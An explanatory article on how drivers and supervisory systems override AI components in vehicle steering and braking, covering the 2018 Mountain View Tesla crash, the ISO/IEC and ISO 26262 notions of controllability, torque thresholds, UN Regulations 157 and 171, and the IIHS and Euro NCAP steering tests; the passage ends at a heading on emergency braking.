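# Overriding AI systems in safety-critical vehicle functions

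## What does it mean to override an AI component in a vehicle?

An override is an input that takes priority over a command from a vehicle's own control system. In many cars, that command now depends on an AI component, which is a part of the control system whose behaviour comes from a trained model. Examples include a network that finds lane lines in camera images and a learned planner that picks the path. Such components make mistakes that their designers did not foresee. An override lets a person or another system correct the steering, braking or acceleration before a mistake does harm.

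A stretch of US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, provides one example of a successful override and one of an override that never happened. On the morning of 27 February 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling there with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance suite, active and the driver's hands on the wheel. Autosteer, the lane-keeping function, turned the wheel 6 degrees towards a gore area, the painted triangle where an exit ramp splits from the main lanes. The gore area ended at a concrete barrier. Two seconds later the wheel turned 1.3 degrees the other way. GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* reported these figures from the car's logs in the files of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which gave no further details. Fox Business' *Tesla driver in fatal crash had reported problems before with 'Autopilot' feature* reported that the data showed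 the driver taking corrective action on earlier trips, so he very probably made the small turn back.

On 23 March the car steered into the same gore and nobody corrected it. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* records that the car hit the end of the barrier at about 71 mph and that the driver died. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the car had also steered towards the spot four days before the crash.

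Nearly every function of this kind follows the same steps. Sensors, mainly cameras in a lane-keeping system, record the road. The AI component estimates from the images where the lane is. A motion controller computes the steering angle that would keep the car in the middle of the estimated lane, and an actuator, here an electric motor on the steering gear, applies it. On 23 March the error was in the estimate. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports that the system lost the lane lines near the split and began to follow lines that led left into the gore. About 3.5 seconds before impact it detected a right-hand line with high confidence, and by then the car was nearly centred between the gore's painted borders. The NTSB attributed the steering to "system limitations" and did not identify a broken part.

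A driver who turns the wheel at such a moment overrides the system's last step, steering, but doesn't correct the lane estimate that the steering depends on. The February correction fixed the car's path on one morning but not the cause of the error, so the same error could come back.

Autopilot was a driver assistance system, which the driver must supervise throughout. In a later inquiry into two fatal crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars, the NTSB explained that the system steers and controls speed, while the driver does everything else, including watching for hazards and for failures of the automation. In automated driving, the system performs the whole driving task while it is active. The industry uses a scale from the engineering body SAE International, which has six levels. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level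 2 it does both while the driver supervises. A Level 3 system drives by itself under set conditions but can demand that a person take over. Level 4 needs no such person within its set conditions, and Level 5 would need none anywhere. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) groups Levels 3 to 5 together as highly automated. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 also matters most for overriding. Below it, the driver's override is the main safeguard against a wrong command. Well above it, the driver's seat may be empty, so someone or something other than a driver in that seat must be able to intervene.

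### The ISO/IEC account of controllability

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use the term "controllability" for the property that made the February correction possible. By their definition, an AI system is controllable if it is built so that a controller can step in and change what it does. The definition appears in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary standard that engineers usually cite as 22989. A more specialised document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200 for short, adopts the definition and builds a framework on it.

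A controller is an authorised human or another external agent that performs a control. In the narrow engineering sense used here, "control" means comparing what the system does with what it should do and acting on the difference, as the driver did on 27 February. The word "authorised" excludes an intruder who sends steering commands over a hacked link, even if the car obeys them.

The controller works through control points, the places on a system's interface where someone can apply a control. A control point may be a physical device such as a switch, a software function or a receiver for signals. In the Tesla, the control points included the steering wheel, the brake pedal and the lever that turned Autopilot on and off. Taking over a set of control points is called engagement of control, and releasing them is called disengagement. Together they make up a transfer of control, in which one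 controller replaces another.

People who test automated cars usually use "disengagement" to mean that the automation stops controlling the car, but in TS 8200 it is the controller who disengages. A driver who grabs the wheel is therefore engaging control in the TS 8200 sense, while a test log would record a disengagement. A transfer of control doesn't by itself include any correction. ISO/IEC describe it as a handover of control points, so a driver can have taken the wheel without having turned it yet.

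The framework also classifies system states. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states, including uncertain ones, count as unsafe. By this definition, the Tesla was in an unsafe state as soon as it lost the lane lines, seconds before the crash. A system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because a communication link has dropped or a part is defective. On the published evidence, the Tesla was probably never out of control in this sense, because as far as anyone knows its steering and brakes would still have responded when it hit the barrier.

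ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability. The system must show the controller its states well enough to be controlled, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A system can meet one condition without meeting the other.

If the car approached the barrier in thick fog, the system could follow the wrong lines while its display showed the car centered in a lane and no warning sounded. The driver could easily override the steering by turning the wheel, but would have no reason to. The real crash came close to this. The forward collision warning gave no alert, automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the system held a high-confidence line while the car ran up the gore. Unlike in the fog example, however, a driver looking ahead could have seen the car leave its lane, as this driver apparently had in February, and TS 8200 accepts observable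 characteristics of the system as well as internal parameters. The NTSB attributed the driver's failure to respond to distraction, likely from a phone game, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's engagement as a contributing factor.

In a different case, a loud warning sounds four seconds before impact and an alert driver turns the wheel. The steering controller discards the input because a faulty sensor registers no hand on the wheel, or the motor holds its angle with more force than the driver can overcome. The driver knows exactly what the car is doing but cannot change it. If the brake pedal does not work either, this is the out-of-control state in the strict sense.

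Both conditions concern the system, and neither requires the controller to be awake or to react quickly. A car can meet both while its driver looks at a phone. ISO/IEC therefore call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is a weaker claim than saying that it provides oversight.

### Three meanings of one word

"Controllability" means something different to a safety engineer at a car maker. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines it in its vocabulary part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). An EU-funded glossary, CCAM Taxonomy's *Controllability* (2025), reproduces the definition as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with support from outside measures. Those persons can be the driver, the passengers or people near the vehicle. Engineers rate this driver controllability from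 C0 to C3 when they assess how dangerous a hazard is. It concerns what people can still do once the hazard has arisen.

A vehicle can easily have one of these properties without the other. If a driver is asleep at a steering wheel that turns with little force, the car is controllable in the ISO/IEC sense, but driver controllability is close to nil. Conversely, if a shuttle is moving at walking pace and none of its control points work, nobody can intervene in its functioning, but the people involved can still avoid the harm because pedestrians have time to step aside.

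Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the ISO 26262 notion of controllability presupposes an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. They propose supplementing it with "transferability", the vehicle's capability to switch from its primary driving function to a dedicated fallback and reach a minimal-risk condition in time. Transferability expresses the chance that the fallback succeeds, just as driver controllability expresses the chance that a person reacts successfully. Their version of the ISO 26262 definition replaces "the persons involved" with "the driver", which makes the gap look wider than it is, since passengers and pedestrians are still present without a driver. Their argument still holds for interventions in the driving itself, because pedestrians cannot brake the car. Transferability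 also brings the vehicle standard closer to the ISO/IEC idea of an external agent that need not be human.

Controllability has an older, mathematical meaning in control theory. Electropedia's *controllability* (2013), an entry in IEC's online dictionary, defines a controllable system as one whose inputs, suitably varied over time, can move its state variables from an initial state to a desired final state within a finite time. Take a car with wheelbase L moving at speed v, and let y be its sideways offset from the lane centre, ψ its heading relative to the lane and δ the angle of its front wheels. For small angles, y changes at the rate vψ and ψ changes at the rate (v/L)δ, so steering affects the heading directly and the offset through the heading. The usual test is to write the system as x′ = Ax + Bδ, with x = (y, ψ), and check that the matrix with columns B and AB has a non-zero determinant.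 Here the determinant is −v³/L², which is zero only at standstill, when turning the wheel does not move the car sideways.

On sheer ice the term (v/L)δ drops out and the car is no longer controllable in this sense, although the steering system still accepts the driver's input and turns the front wheels. The electronics meet the ISO/IEC conditions while the car keeps sliding. A car can also pass the controllability test when it can't be controlled in practice, because the test sets no limit on the steering angle or on how long the manoeuvre takes. The Tesla still passes the test when it is ten metres from the barrier at 71 mph, with about a third of a second left.

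### Which vocabulary applies to AI in vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, combines the vocabulary of AI with that of vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full international standard. The specification applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It addresses the risk of unwanted vehicle behaviour that stems from AI elements, whether through random hardware errors, systematic errors or outputs that are not good enough.

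ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends two existing standards for AI elements. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 deals with functions that work as designed but still fall short, which seems to be what the NTSB means by "system limitations". The additions in ISO/PAS 8800 include a model of how errors arise in AI systems and a method for deriving safety requirements. The document covers both AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, such as a learned monitor. ISO considered the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving to define an acceptably safe AI component in detail, so it concentrated on how a manufacturer should build a safety argument for its own project. The document does not cover hazard analysis, including the rating of driver controllability, which is done at the level of the whole vehicle.

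ISO/PAS 8800 takes its AI terms from ISO/IEC 22989 "unless in conflict with safety-specific definitions". The two define "AI system" differently. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as any engineered system that generates outputs such as recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) objects that this includes any system that follows human-written rules, and conventional cruise control would arguably qualify. ISO/PAS 8800 restricts the term to an item or element that uses one or more AI models. "Controllability" may be another exception, since ISO 26262 had already defined it. None of the clause headings in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions controllability or overriding. An engineer who wants the ISO/IEC conditions in a car's specification will probably have to take them from TS 8200.

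None of this wording is final. ISO lists both ISO/PAS 8800 and the vocabulary of ISO 26262 for revision, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 22989 is undergoing an amendment that should add definitions for AI agents.

### Who intervenes, and how

The driver is the most familiar external agent, but "external" means outside the AI component, not necessarily outside the car. In TS 8200, a controllable AI system is a system of systems. One does the AI work, and the other provides the control and counts as the external agent. A supervisory system, which is a separate and usually simpler system that checks the AI component's commands and can replace them, therefore qualifies even if it runs on an adjacent chip. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an edition identical to ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, lists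 such a supervision function, which uses constraints to keep a system within safe limits. An external system is not necessarily independent, since a monitor that relied on the same lane estimate as the AI component would have detected no problem in the Mountain View gore.

The last kind of agent is a remote operator, who watches the vehicle through its cameras and a data link. The control point is a radio receiver, so unlike a driver with a hand on the wheel, a remote operator can lose control if communication is interrupted. ISO/IEC list interrupted communication first among the causes of an out of control state.

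In 22989, an "autonomous" system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight, while a "heteronomous" system operates under those constraints. A driverless taxi that a remote operator can halt is therefore automated and heteronomous, even if its maker calls it autonomous.

The term "override" is used for several kinds of intervention that leave the vehicle in different states. In an override in the strict sense, the agent's input takes priority while the function may stay active. For example, when the driver turns the wheel, the car follows, and lane-keeping may resume once the driver's hands relax. (Vehicle regulations have their own legal definition of "system override".) Deactivation switches the function off, so that it no longer commands the vehicle. One movement can do both, as when a firm turn of the wheel first overrides the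 function and then switches it off. This is convenient but risky, because a driver who believes lane-keeping is still on will relax their hands and wait for steering that does not come.

In a takeover at the system's request, the system detects the problem, whereas in an override the driver does. The system issues a transition demand, asking the driver to take over the driving task, and if nobody responds it carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. It can only issue a transition demand for a problem it detects, and in Mountain View it had found what it rated as a good lane line. When the system fails to detect an error of this sort, an override is the only remedy.

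An emergency stop aims only to bring the vehicle to a standstill. It suits a supervisory system or a remote operator because whoever orders it does not need to steer or know where the road goes. Cutting the power to a factory machine often puts it directly into a safe state. But a car that loses power at 71 mph keeps moving, and a car stopped in the fast lane is not safe by the ISO/IEC definition either, because its state can easily lead to unwanted consequences. Shinde and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to record where a vehicle came to rest, as well as whether it stopped and how fast the fallback began.

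## How does a driver's steering or pedal input take priority over the system?

In most cars with lane centring, the driver and the system turn the front wheels through the same shaft. The system sends its commands to the electric power-steering motor, which in manual driving only assists the driver. When the driver overrides the system, the driver and the motor therefore first apply opposing torques to the shaft, and software then reduces or removes the motor's torque. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (2023), by Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, describes how production cars do this. The group includes engineers from JTEKT, which makes steering systems.

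Suppose lane centring is on and the AI component wrongly estimates that the lane bends to the left. The motion controller sets a target steering angle, and the motor applies torque until the measured angle matches it. The driver can see that the lane runs straight and pushes the wheel to the right. Between the steering wheel and the steering gear lies a torsion bar, a short rod that twists slightly under load. A sensor measures the twist, and the software computes the torque T from it:

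T = K(θw − θp)

Here K is the stiffness of the bar, θw the angle of the steering wheel above it and θp the angle of the pinion, the small gear below it. The software compares T with a threshold and may also check how long T has stayed above it. Once the driver's input passes these checks, the software sets the gain on the system's steering effort to zero, so the motor stops pulling left and returns to assisting the driver. In the lane-centring systems that Nakade and colleagues describe, lane centring resumes automatically when the driver's torque falls back below the threshold.

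Until the driver's input reaches the threshold, the motor resists it, because an angle controller corrects any deviation from its target, whether wind or a person caused it. Many such controllers also have an integrator, a term that grows as long as the deviation lasts, so a driver holding the wheel off target would feel a steadily rising push. Lane-centring software therefore switches the integrator off when the driver steers.

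The torque reading is only indirect evidence of what the driver wants. A knee against the rim or a heavy hand at the bottom of the wheel also twists the bar. A pothole that jerks the front wheels does too, because the bar has to accelerate the steering wheel. A steering wheel with a moment of inertia of 0.04 kg·m² that accelerates at 20 rad/s² would give a reading of 0.8 N·m with nobody touching it. Nakade and colleagues write that no available sensor measures the driver's activity reliably enough to adjust the controller by it. A fixed threshold is a crude substitute, but it works with the torque sensor already in the power steering.

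### Setting the threshold

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment, limits the steering effort needed to override the system to 50 N during automatic lane changes and emergency steering to avoid a collision. This force at the rim is roughly the weight of five kilograms, and on a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m it produces a torque of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 N·m. *UN Regulation No. 171* (2024) sets the same 50 N limit for Level 2 systems.

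A draft of the rules on automatic steering required the system to suppress "excessive intervention" so that the driver could still steer. OICA, the international association of car makers, proposed objective thresholds instead in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). A numerical threshold is easier to test, but 50 N is only a maximum, and a manufacturer can choose any lower value.

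Raising the torque threshold for an override blocks more accidental inputs but also misses more deliberate ones. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose that knees, resting hands and potholes produce 10,000 accidental torque peaks over some period, and that a fraction e^(−2T) of them exceeds a threshold of T newton metres. In the same period, drivers make 1,000 deliberate corrections, whose peak torques are normally distributed with a mean of 4 N·m and a standard deviation of 1 N·m.

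| Threshold (N·m) | Accidental overrides | Missed overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,353 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 498 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 183 | 23 |
| 2.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 3.0 | 25 | 159 |

If missed and accidental overrides were equally harmful, 2.5 N·m would be the best of these values. If one missed override did as much harm as a hundred accidental ones, 1.5 N·m would be best. Their relative harm depends on what the car does after an override. An accidental override does little harm if lane centring resumes by itself after a second. But if lane centring stays off and the driver doesn't notice, nobody may be steering, and an accidental override could be more dangerous than a missed one.

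The example overstates missed overrides because it does not account for drivers usually pushing harder when they meet resistance. A threshold that is too high therefore mostly delays the override. If the driver's torque rises by 10 N·m per second, it reaches 9.5 N·m 0.7 seconds later than it reaches 2.5 N·m, and at the 71 mph of the Mountain View crash a car covers about 22 metres in that time. Requiring the torque to last 0.2 seconds would filter out many potholes, but at that speed the car would also travel about 6 metres further before every genuine override.

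### The brake and the accelerator

Pedal input is handled by comparing the driver's request with the system's, so the driver does not have to overpower the system physically. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, requests deceleration or acceleration from the brakes and engine. A sensor on the brake pedal turns the driver's press into the same kind of request, and under the simplest arbitration rule the car applies the larger deceleration. If the system is braking at 2 m/s² behind a lorry and the driver presses hard enough to request 5 m/s², the car brakes at 5 m/s². If the driver requests only 1 m/s², the car continues braking at 2 m/s² and the driver's input has no effect.

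Pressing the brake pedal can only add braking, so a driver whose car brakes unnecessarily, perhaps because the AI component has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, must press the accelerator. The software then compares the acceleration corresponding to the pedal position with the system's own and applies the higher one.

United Nations Regulation 171 treats accelerator and braking overrides differently. After an accelerator override, the system must resume speed control by itself, up to the current maximum speed, but after a braking override it must not resume until the driver takes a separate action. This makes sense because a driver who brakes has often seen a hazard that the system missed, and automatically returning to the set speed would take the car towards it, whereas a driver who accelerates usually just wants to get past something.

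### The override rules in UN Regulation 157

Level 3 systems need stricter rules because the driver may legitimately be looking elsewhere when an input arrives. The version of *UN Regulation No. 157* that entered into force on 4 January 2023 covers automated lane keeping systems, which perform the whole driving task at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or unseparated oncoming traffic. Its paragraph 2.13 defines a system override as a situation in which the driver's input to a control has priority over the system's longitudinal or lateral control (its control of speed or steering) "while the system is still active".

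For steering, paragraph 6.3.1 requires the driver's input to override the system's lateral control when it exceeds a reasonable threshold "designed to prevent unintentional override". The threshold must include both a specified force and a specified duration. It must also vary with parameters that include the driver's attentiveness, which the system checks during the input. Under paragraph 6.3.1.1 the driver counts as attentive if the system confirms at least one of these:

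- the driver is looking primarily at the road ahead
- the driver is looking at the rear-view mirrors
- the driver's head movement is directed primarily towards the driving task

The regulation gives no figures for force or duration. The manufacturer has to demonstrate its thresholds, and its reasons for varying them, to the technical service, the organisation that tests the vehicle for approval. The regulation also doesn't state whether attentiveness should raise or lower the threshold, but lowering it seems the only sensible choice. A torque of 2 N·m on the wheel is very probably deliberate if the driver is watching the road, but could come from an elbow if the driver is reading. In terms of the table above, attentive drivers produce fewer accidental peaks, so a low threshold causes fewer unintended overrides. The drawback is that the override then depends partly on a camera. If the camera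 cannot confirm the gaze of a driver who has just looked up in alarm, that driver may have to push harder or longer than one whose gaze has been confirmed.

The rules for the two pedals differ. Under paragraph 6.3.2, a brake input must override the system's control of speed if it produces a higher deceleration than the system does, or if it holds the vehicle at a standstill. Under paragraph 6.3.3, an accelerator input "may" override that control, so a manufacturer could let the accelerator have no effect on speed. The input must not cause the system to stop meeting the regulation's requirements. Paragraph 6.3.4 adds that any input to either pedal above a reasonable threshold must immediately start a transition demand, the system's request that the driver take over. A gentle press on the brake while the system is braking harder can therefore start the request without changing the car's deceleration.

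Under paragraph 6.2.5.1, overriding the system by steering or with a pedal also switches it off if the driver is holding the steering wheel. The exception is steering input that the system has suppressed, which it may do when it detects that the input creates an imminent collision risk. A driver who brakes hard without holding the wheel takes over only the speed. The system keeps steering and asks the driver to take over, and it must ordinarily wait at least ten seconds after the request begins before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre.

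This prevents a moment when neither the driver nor the system is in control. For the same reason, the off switch must be designed so that the driver has control of the steering at the moment of deactivation, for example by placing the switch on the wheel. A steering override in the sense of paragraph 2.13 will often be very short, because the movement that overrides the system normally deactivates it too. During a transition demand or a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver can deactivate the system just by taking hold of the wheel in response, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive.

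### Switching control or blending it

A threshold of this kind passes steering back and forth between the driver and the system, which researchers call traded control. In haptic shared control, both apply torque to the wheel continuously, and the driver can feel which way the system is trying to steer. Most cars with Level 2 systems combine the two approaches, blending the torques while the driver pushes gently on the wheel and switching to manual steering when the driver pushes hard.

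Nakade and colleagues explain that in the blended range, the motor behaves much like a spring with a damper. The driver feels an opposing torque of about G(kΔ + dΔ′), where Δ is the angle between the actual steering position and the system's target, Δ′ is the rate at which that angle changes, k is the stiffness, d is the damping, and G is a gain between 0 and 1. With an illustrative stiffness of 0.5 N·m per degree, holding the wheel 4 degrees off the target takes 2 N·m when G = 1 and 1 N·m when G = 0.5.

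If the threshold in this example is also 2 N·m, the driver reaches it at 4 degrees. G then drops to zero and the opposing torque disappears while the driver is still applying 2 N·m, so the wheel can turn further than the driver meant. Nakade and colleagues call such operation discontinuous and uncomfortable, and partly blame it for drivers' low acceptance of assistance systems. They also say that a less stiff controller is easier to override but follows curves worse, which is one reason many production systems have trouble on bends.

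Their alternative, admittance control, separates the two tasks. The software uses the measured torque to estimate how far the driver wants to deviate from the planned path and adds that angle to the system's target. A stiff controller then tracks the sum. An added function sets how strongly the system resists as the driver steers more firmly. A second, which they call inclusion, shifts the planned path itself if the driver's deviation is large and lasts long enough, so a driver who has moved over a lane no longer has to hold the car there against a constant pull.

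Five drivers tried four versions of this on a test vehicle, making double lane changes at 60 km/h. Steering effort fell most clearly when inclusion was active. The sample is far too small to show how drivers in general would respond, but the mechanical reason for the lower effort is clear. Another setting of the same system matters more for overriding. When the researchers set the software to compete with the driver, resistance rose with the driver's effort, and the driver could not push the car off its path before the steering system reached its maximum capacity. The hardware was the same, so when a motor is strong enough to steer the car, software largely determines whether the driver can override it.

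One way to give the driver priority is to limit the steering motor's torque. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), a simulator study with 15 drivers, capped the guidance torque at 5 N·m so that the driver could always override it by pushing harder. This works without a threshold, and even if the software fails to recognise the driver's input. However, the driver has to keep pushing for as long as the motor's torque opposes their steering. The method also requires a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, which a steer-by-wire car does not have.

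In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether blending helps a driver catch an error, using 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road and overtook slower traffic while the automation steered along a recorded path. In every automated run, the path at some point led into a motorcyclist without warning, as if the system had failed to detect the rider. The drivers had no pedals, so only steering could prevent the crash. Each driver made four runs with shared control and four with traded control. In the traded runs, a driver torque above 0.2 N·m cut the automation's authority to zero, and that authority returned gradually once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

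Drivers responded sooner with shared control than with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and their peak steering torque was 0.57 standard deviations lower. They also kept a somewhat larger time margin to the motorcyclist. The two modes did not differ measurably in how hard, on average, the driver and the automation pulled against each other. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how it was measured. The measurement ended when the two torques first conflicted in shared control, but when authority passed to the driver in traded control. George and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and deliberately chose simple versions of both modes.

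Longer reaction times were associated with higher ratings for having sufficient control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, so the ratings were a poor guide to how quickly drivers reacted. Drivers felt less understood by the vehicle when the torques conflicted more strongly. In written answers, they said resistance to their inputs was one of the things that reduced their sense of control.

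*Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) reports a simulator study in which 18 people made double lane changes, both while attentive and while distracted. Guidance that adapted to the muscle activity in the driver's forearm lowered workload and the risk of leaving the lane, compared with both manual driving and guidance of fixed strength. Under fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel. This is harmless when the guidance is right, but if the AI component picks the wrong lane line, a driver who has learned to follow the wheel will probably be slower to oppose it.

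### Partial override and mode confusion

Speed control and lane centring are separate functions, so a driver can override one and leave the other running. Under United Nations Regulation 171, the system may stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority. Pressing the brake ends speed control until the driver restarts it, but lane centring may continue. Turning the wheel overrides lane centring, but the car may keep holding its speed. The system drops from Level 2 to Level 1 while it provides only one of the two functions.

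Mode confusion occurs when a driver is mistaken about which functions are still on. A driver who brakes for a merging van and still feels the wheel moving may assume that the car will slow down for the next van too. After steering round debris, a driver may assume that the car is still holding its lane because it is still holding 70 mph. The second mistake seems worse, because a car without steering assistance can leave its lane within a few seconds.

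Some drivers wrongly believe that their system's lane centring stays on when they steer within the lane. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Its *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports the results. The owners watched a video of a driver gently moving a car from one side of its lane to the other, then said how their own system would respond. In Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, lane centring stays on during this manoeuvre. In Tesla's Autopilot, it stops and the driver has to switch it on again. In General Motors' Super Cruise, it also stops, but it returns by itself after the driver has brought the car back to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, sometimes with a delay. Owners of all these systems tended to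 believe that theirs stayed on.

The survey also asked what the owners would do in several filmed situations. In one, they were about to overtake a pickup whose trailer was weaving in and out of its lane. Owners of the systems that stay on, which IIHS calls cooperative, were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep driving hands-free and 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side. When the pickup and trailer held steady on the lane line, the figures were 40% and 26%. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about whether they would drive hands-free.

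Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, plausibly suggests that drivers learn not to touch the wheel if every touch switches the system off. The difference appeared even though many owners were wrong about how their systems worked, so habit may matter more than knowledge. But these are stated intentions, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in other ways. Permission to drive hands-free does not explain the result by itself, because each group contained one system that allowed it and one that did not.

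When a driver deactivates a Level 3 system, United Nations Regulation 157 requires a visual signal, and also an acoustic one unless an audible transition demand came first. It also forbids an automatic change to another function that continuously steers or controls speed, which prevents the car from switching to Level 2 without the driver noticing. Regulation 171 is less strict about Level 2 systems. It requires the system to tell the driver whether each feature is active or on stand-by, and its messages must be unambiguous and timely, but it doesn't prescribe a particular sound for a steering override.

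### How testers rate cooperative steering

IIHS has turned its preference for systems that stay on into a test. In IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), a driver on a straight road at the speed limit, or at 45 mph on a test track, steers gently to one side until the wheels are within 30 cm of the lane line. The driver holds the car there for at least five seconds and lets go. The grade depends on what lane centring does, and the worst of three runs counts:

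| Behaviour of lane centring | Grade | Demerits |
|---|---|---|
| Stays active throughout | Good | 0 |
| Pauses, returns within 3 seconds, and the change is clear to the driver | Acceptable | 3 |
| Pauses and returns within 3 seconds, but the change is not clear | Marginal | 6 |
| Switches off, and the driver must reactivate it | Poor | 10 |

The middle grades differ only in how well the car informs the driver, so the test penalizes mode confusion as well as lost assistance. A system needs fewer than ten demerits across all seven categories for a good overall rating, so a poor grade in this category rules out a good overall rating.

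Of the 14 systems in IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* ratings, from model years 2021 to 2024, 11 earned a good grade for cooperative steering. Super Cruise, Autopilot and the beta version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving earned a poor one. The Tesla results apply to software from 2023. Super Cruise probably got its poor grade because the test driver lets go near the lane line, while the system waits for the car to return to the centre. Cooperative steering is achievable, but it does not make a system safe by itself. Nine of the 11 systems with a good grade were rated poor overall, mostly because of weak driver monitoring, warnings or safety features.

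The IIHS test does not measure steering torque, so a system that stayed on but was hard to steer against could still pass. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, measures the effort directly. Under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), the test car travels at 72 km/h in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The tester steers smoothly to one side and back over four seconds, as if to avoid a pothole, and the car comes within about 15 cm of the lane edge. The laboratory records the peak torque with lane centring on and off, averaged over three runs each. A second test takes the car about half a metre over the line.

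Euro NCAP gives up to 25 points for what it calls driving collaboration, and 5 of them depend on the torque the driver needs to steer. A car gets all 5 if the driver needs no more than 2.5 N·m with the system on. Above that, the score depends on how much the system adds to the normal steering torque, and it falls to zero once the torque has doubled. The worse result of the two tests counts. To get the other 20 points, a car must need less than 5 N·m and its lane centring must respond correctly to each manoeuvre. It must keep assisting throughout the pothole manoeuvre. During a partial lane change, it may pause if it resumes by itself once the car is back in its lane. During a full lane change, it must pause and then resume in the new lane.

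A torque of 5 N·m corresponds to a force of about 26 N at a steering wheel radius of 0.19 m, roughly half the legal limit. Euro NCAP also requires a car with assisted driving to earn at least half of the 25 driving collaboration points to score any points for driver monitoring in its main safety rating. A car that takes 9 N·m to override can be approved under the UN rules, but it can earn at most 5 driving collaboration points, so it scores nothing for driver monitoring.

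## When may the system resist or delay an override?

Making a car easier to override also makes mistaken overrides more likely. A driver who looks up from a screen, sees brake lights and jerks the wheel may steer into the path of a lorry in the next lane. Another may press the accelerator instead of the brake, then press harder when the car doesn't slow down. Thresholds don't stop these inputs, because they filter out weak and brief ones and a frightened driver pushes hard. Some rules therefore let the system resist, but it is difficult to define when it should, because it could also refuse a correct input.

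### The exceptions for automated lane keeping

According to the introduction to United Nations Regulation 157, the driver of a car with a Level 3 lane keeping system can override it "at any time", but three later provisions qualify this.

Under paragraph 6.3.6, the system may suppress or weaken steering and pedal inputs if it detects that they create an imminent collision risk. Such a risk exists when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the collision. If the other vehicle keeps its speed and the closing speed is u m/s, this point comes at a distance of u²/(2 × 5) metres. Suppose the car is doing 110 km/h and the driver steers towards a lane where a lorry is doing 80 km/h. The closing speed is 8.3 m/s, so the system may hold the car in its lane if the lorry is less than about 7 metres ahead. If the lorry were stationary, the distance would be about 93 metres.

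The trigger is fairly narrow, because the danger has to come from the driver's own input. But the paragraph does not require a second sensor to confirm the danger, or any check on whether the driver is avoiding something worse. For example, if the driver swerves towards a van on the hard shoulder to avoid a ladder in the lane that the system has not detected, the system registers only the van and may resist. Even when the system suppresses a pedal input, a firm press on either pedal still starts a transition demand, because paragraph 6.3.6 leaves that rule in place.

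Under paragraph 6.2.5.3, the system may delay its deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has gone. In such a manoeuvre, the system brakes at more than 5 m/s² or swerves to avoid an imminent collision. Without the delay, a driver who turned the wheel in alarm could switch the system off, and the car would stop braking when braking was most needed. The driver's steering input can still have priority during the delay, while the system goes on braking. The delay will probably be short, because a car braking at 8 m/s² from 130 km/h stops in 4.5 seconds.

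The widest exception covers severe failures, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a burst tyre. Paragraph 6.3.7 allows "different strategies" for overriding in these cases, and paragraph 6.2.5.4 does the same for deactivation. After a burst tyre, a manufacturer might fade out the system's steering torque instead of dropping it at the driver's first touch. The regulation's only limits on these strategies are that the manufacturer must declare them and the technical service assesses whether they hand control to the driver safely.

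### Emergency braking, which the driver may cancel

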